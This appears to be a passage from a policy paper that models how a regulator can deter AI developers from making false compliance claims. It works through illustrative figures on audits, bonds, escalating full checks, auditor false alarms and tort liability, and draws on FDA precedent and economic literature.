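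The government has to learn about missed violations from someone other than the auditor. Suppose good methods cost an auditor $1 million a year, the fee is $1.2 million, and a poor auditor spends nothing and finds nothing. An auditor loses its fee if an insider exposes a false claim it missed. A developer that faces the poor auditor makes ten false claims, and insiders expose each with a probability of 20 per cent. The poor auditor then has an 11 per cent chance of keeping its fee, so it can expect to earn about $130,000, while the good auditor earns $200,000 after its costs. If the developer makes only one false claim, the poor auditor keeps its fee four times in five, and the fee would have to be at least $5 million for good methods to be as profitable as poor ones. Tips from insiders therefore help to keep auditors honest, even when the auditors' own checks are the main deterrent to developers.

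## The instruments combined: a worked example

Even with reliable auditors, a regulator has to combine its sanctions so that they deter repeated lies as well as a single one. Suppose a developer would gain $80 million from each false claim. The regulator spends 2,000 expert hours a year auditing a quarter of the developer's 200 claims, and fines it $100 million for each lie found. The developer has also posted a $300 million bond, just enough to make a single lie unprofitable, and the law does not count it towards the cap. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the earlier cases.

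### One bond and many lies

The developer pays a fine for every lie the regulator finds, but it can lose the bond only once. If it makes k false claims, each with a 20 per cent chance of detection, the regulator catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − a·d)^k. Each lie still earns $60 million on average after the fine. Lying therefore does not pay when

B·(1 − (1 − a·d)^k) ≥ k·(g − a·d·L).

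The right-hand side grows with every lie, but the left-hand side can't exceed the bond. Ten lies would earn the developer $600 million after fines, and the regulator would have an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one, so deterring them would take a bond of $672 million. Deterring 200 lies would take a bond of $12 billion, which would cost the developer $720 million a year at the cost of capital assumed earlier.

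Posting a separate $300 million bond for each of the 200 claims would take $60 billion. Theory favours using one bond to cover them all. Laux (2001), in *Limited-Liability and Incentive Contracting with Multiple Projects*, shows that putting several projects under one manager relaxes the constraint created by the manager's limited liability. A shared bond works only if a developer that has lied about one claim still has a reason not to lie about another.

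### Checking everything after one lie

Escalation gives the developer that reason. Under the rule assumed here, if the regulator proves one lie, it checks the 150 claims it had not sampled that year. Under Harrington's scheme, the regulator watches a violator more closely in future, whereas this rule applies to claims that the developer has already filed and can no longer change.

A check exposes a given lie with probability d. The lie still escapes if the regulator did not draw it and caught none of the other k − 1 lies. The average number of lies that the regulator finds is therefore

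k·d·[1 − (1 − a)·(1 − a·d)^(k − 1)].

With two lies, the probability of a fine is 0.64 instead of 0.40, so the average fine rises from $40 million to $64 million. The table shows the developer's average profit after fines and forfeiture. The last two columns both include a $300 million bond.

| False claims | Chance of catching at least one | Bond needed without escalation | Profit without escalation | Profit with escalation |
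|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 per cent | $300 million | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 per cent | $333 million | $12 million | −$12 million |
| 3 | 49 per cent | $369 million | $34 million | −$31 million |
| 5 | 67 per cent | $446 million | $98 million | −$79 million |
| 10 | 89 per cent | $672 million | $332 million | −$187 million |
| 200 | Nearly 100 per cent | $12 billion | $11.7 billion | −$300 million |

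With escalation, every further lie leaves the developer worse off. If it lies about everything, the full check exposes about 160 lies. The $16 billion in fines alone cancels the whole gain, and the developer also loses its bond. An honest developer never triggers the full check, so the routine work stays at 2,000 hours. Without the bond and escalation, deterring the same lies would take 8,000 hours.

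A cautious regulator would set the bond somewhat higher, because the developer only breaks even on a single lie and the students in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment responded to escalation less sharply than theory predicts.

Das and colleagues prove that an authority gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the reports it receives. This doesn't rule out escalation with five developers, because the proof assumes so many people that no single report affects the overall pattern. Escalation also responds to proven lies, not to what developers report.

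### Keeping the threat believable

A full check takes 6,000 hours on top of the routine work, or about three more full-time specialists. The regulator needs access to these specialists even if it never uses them. Suppose it oversees five such developers and can do only one full check a year. If four are honest, the fifth loses an average of $300 million by lying about everything. If all five lie about everything and the regulator picks one at random to check, each gains an average of $9.3 billion. Universal honesty and universal lying can therefore both persist.

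In *The dynamics of deterrence*, Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) find that, in the same kind of situation in criminal law, making punishment more certain can tip people from many violations to few, after which the authority punishes less in total. The AI regulator could do this by publishing the order in which it would carry out full checks. The first developer on the list would know that a proven lie meant a full check, so it would be honest. The second would then know that the specialists were free to check it, so it would be honest too, and so on down the list. This works only if false alarms do not use up the specialists' time.

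The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had a rule of this kind. Investigations that began in 1988 found that 11 makers of generic drugs had falsified data in applications to the agency, and that four FDA employees had accepted illegal gratuities. Under the policy that followed, *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), an untrue statement in one application can lead the FDA to assess the validity of a company's other pending applications. The agency generally stops reviewing their scientific merits during that assessment, which works like a suspension. A company that wants to replace fraudulent data must file a new application, which a senior executive must certify as true, instead of correcting the original.

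The FDA expects the company to hire outside consultants to look for further wrongdoing, and to let the agency see their reports when the company does. An AI regulator could likewise have the developer pay for a full check. That would save public money but not expert hours, because the consultants would come from the same small pool of experts.

The FDA has rarely used the policy. At its last recorded revision, in December 2021, the *Application Integrity Policy List* named 11 companies, five of them out of business, and the FDA had added none since October 2011. The threat of being listed may have deterred other companies from lying, or the FDA may have been reluctant to list them. The FDA also decides case by case how far to investigate, whereas the calculation above assumes that a full check follows every proven lie.

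### Larger gains, weaker checks and a broader cap

The example works partly because of the values chosen. When the regulator checks every claim, each false one costs the developer d·L, or $80 million, on average, which is exactly what it earns. If the gain were any larger, a developer that lied about everything would profit from each claim even with full checking, and only the bond would deter it.

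| Change to the example | Bond that deters one lie | Bond that deters any number of lies, with escalation |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $300 million |
| Gain of $40 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Gain of $90 million | $350 million | $2 billion |
| Detection rate of 0.9 | $256 million | $256 million |
| Detection rate of 0.7 | $357 million | $2 billion |
| One cap covers fine and bond | No bond is enough | No bond is enough |

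The bond and escalation cut the routine work by three-quarters, but they hardly raise the largest gain the regulator can deter when a developer may lie about everything. That limit was already $80 million when the regulator checked every claim.

There are two ways past it. During escalation, the regulator could have a second team check every claim again. If the two teams' mistakes were independent, they would together expose 96 per cent of lies, which would deter gains of up to $96 million. The routine work would not change, but a full check would take 14,000 extra hours instead of 6,000. Alternatively, the regulator could suspend sales. With a gain of $90 million and a $350 million bond, lying about everything would earn $1.65 billion. A company of OpenAI's size would lose that much in a 31-day suspension, at the $54 million a day assumed earlier. A regulator that had just proved 160 lies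 would also find a suspension easier to justify.

Damage to a developer's reputation can replace part of the bond. In Shi and colleagues' formula for computing companies, every dollar of future earnings lost after a failed audit reduces the necessary stake by a dollar, if the company forfeits its whole stake. If a proven lie also cost the AI developer $100 million in lost customers, a $200 million bond would deter a single lie. But like the bond, this loss would do little to deter 200 lies if the developer suffered it only once.

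As before, the bond adds nothing if one cap covers both it and the fine. An annual cap on fines would weaken deterrence almost as much. If fines were capped at $100 million a year, ten lies would earn the developer $800 million and cost it $357 million on average, including the bond. Proving more lies through the full check would not add to the penalty.

Escalating penalties also work only if the developer can pay them. Suppose a court can reach only $400 million of its assets besides the bond, because the developer has already spent what it gained from lying. Ten lies would bring in $800 million and cost the developer about $625 million on average, so lying would be profitable. A start-up's limited assets can therefore make escalation ineffective even when the law sets no annual cap.

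### When auditors are wrong

Suppose next that auditors wrongly flag 1 per cent of the true claims they check. An honest developer that faces 50 checks a year then has at least one false alarm in about 39 per cent of years (1 − 0.99^50). The regulator runs a full check in each of those years, so escalation adds about 2,400 expert hours a year on average and more than doubles the regulator's work on that developer.

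Without an appeal, the developer also loses an average of $118 million a year in wrongful forfeitures. This assumes that false alarms cost it the bond at most once a year, whereas the earlier calculation of the bond's cost assumed that every false alarm did. Wrongful fines add $109 million, more than half of it from false alarms on the 150 additional claims checked.

A second review reduces all of these costs. Before a finding counts, another team spends 40 hours examining the flagged claim without knowing who flagged it. The table assumes the second team corrects nine in ten false alarms.

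| Effect on an honest developer, yearly average | No second review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a full check | 39 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Extra expert hours, including reviews | 2,400 | 320 |
| Wrongful forfeiture | $118 million | $15 million |
| Wrongful fines | $109 million | $6 million |

The scheme costs an honest developer about $38 million a year with a second review and about $246 million without one. Both figures include the $18 million cost of tying up the bond. Closer scrutiny is also costly. In an earlier version of their study of air pollution, Blundell and colleagues estimated that being a high priority violator cost a plant as much as a fine of $10,900 a quarter.

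The second team must not be too lenient. If it also cleared one real lie in ten, the detection rate would fall from 0.8 to 0.72, and the bond would have to rise to $344 million to deter one lie and to $1.6 billion to deter 200. The regulator should therefore finish the second review before it starts a full check, but immediately order the developer to preserve its records so that the delay does not help it hide a lie.

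Honest mistakes cause similar trouble, because if a developer gets two of its 200 claims wrong by accident, an auditor has a 36 per cent chance of finding at least one. Brundage and colleagues describe safe harbour rules that can reduce or waive the penalty for a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, except in serious or bad-faith cases. In this example, the regulator could exempt any claim that the developer corrected before the audit draw. If the exemption continued after the draw, a dishonest developer could wait to see which claims the regulator had chosen and correct only those.

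### Regulation and liability together

The scheme punishes false claims whether or not they hurt anyone. Liability for harm could replace the scheme if the two are substitutes, or strengthen it if they are complements. Economists long treated liability and regulation as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper to run. For example, they would use lawsuits to deal with a neighbour who carelessly fells a tree, and regulation to deal with air pollution.

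*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows why both may be worth having. A regulator that cannot tell how much harm each company might do has to set one standard for all of them. Companies know their own risks, so liability leads the more dangerous ones to take more care. But liability is a weaker incentive if victims might not sue or a company cannot pay.

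In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on who causes it. Without liability, the best standard requires everyone to spend $86 on care. With liability, if everyone has $80,000 in assets and victims sue nine times in ten, the best standard falls to $70. It then binds only people who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the others spend more than that on care. If assets are $60,000 and victims sue only half the time, the best standard returns to $86 and liability adds nothing.

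Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987; journal version 1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone escapes a lawsuit or goes bankrupt. In their model, a company pays damages only if a court finds that it took too little care, and it cannot be sure how much care the court will require. If it is only slightly unsure, it takes too much care, because a little more care makes it much less likely to be found liable. If it is very unsure, it takes too little. They give genetic engineering as an example of a technology with great uncertainty, and AI is probably similar.

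A legal minimum raises care whether companies would otherwise take too little or too much, so it helps only those that would take too little. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that when liability and a legal minimum are used together, the minimum should generally be below the ideal level of care, because liability pushes companies beyond the minimum. In a comment on the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) call this argument a conjecture and try to complete it.

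Unlike the bond, liability in the worked example can grow with the number of lies. If each lie exposed the developer to an average of $10 million in damages, the same $300 million bond and escalation rule would deter gains of up to $90 million instead of $80 million. Offering a liability shield in return for posting a bond would remove that extra deterrence. But liability applies only after harm occurs, so it could not replace the audits.

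### What to adopt first

The bond and the full check both depend on the regulator catching a first lie, so the audits have to come first. The audits also provide evidence of how often auditors make mistakes. Five developers would mean 250 routine checks a year. If none produced a false alarm, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident only that the false-alarm rate was below about 1.2 per cent. Confirming a rate below 0.1 per cent would take about 12 years of such results, so the second review should start when the audits do.

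Escalation should come before the bond. The table shows how much a developer could make from lying at each stage if each lie gains it $80 million.

| Instruments in place | Most profitable number of lies | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and capped fine | 200 | $12 billion |
| Audits, fine and bond | 200 | $11.7 billion |
| Audits, fine and escalation | 4 or 5 | $123 million |
| Audits, fine, bond and escalation | None | 0 |

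Escalation alone removes about 99 per cent of the profit from lying and ties up none of an honest developer's money. The bond removes the rest, but only if a legislature first exempts forfeiture from the liability cap.

Administrative costs also favour this order. Shavell points out that liability costs money to administer only after harm occurs, while regulation costs money whether or not it does. Escalation has a similar advantage because the regulator works the extra 6,000 hours only after a finding, although it needs the specialists to be available from the start.
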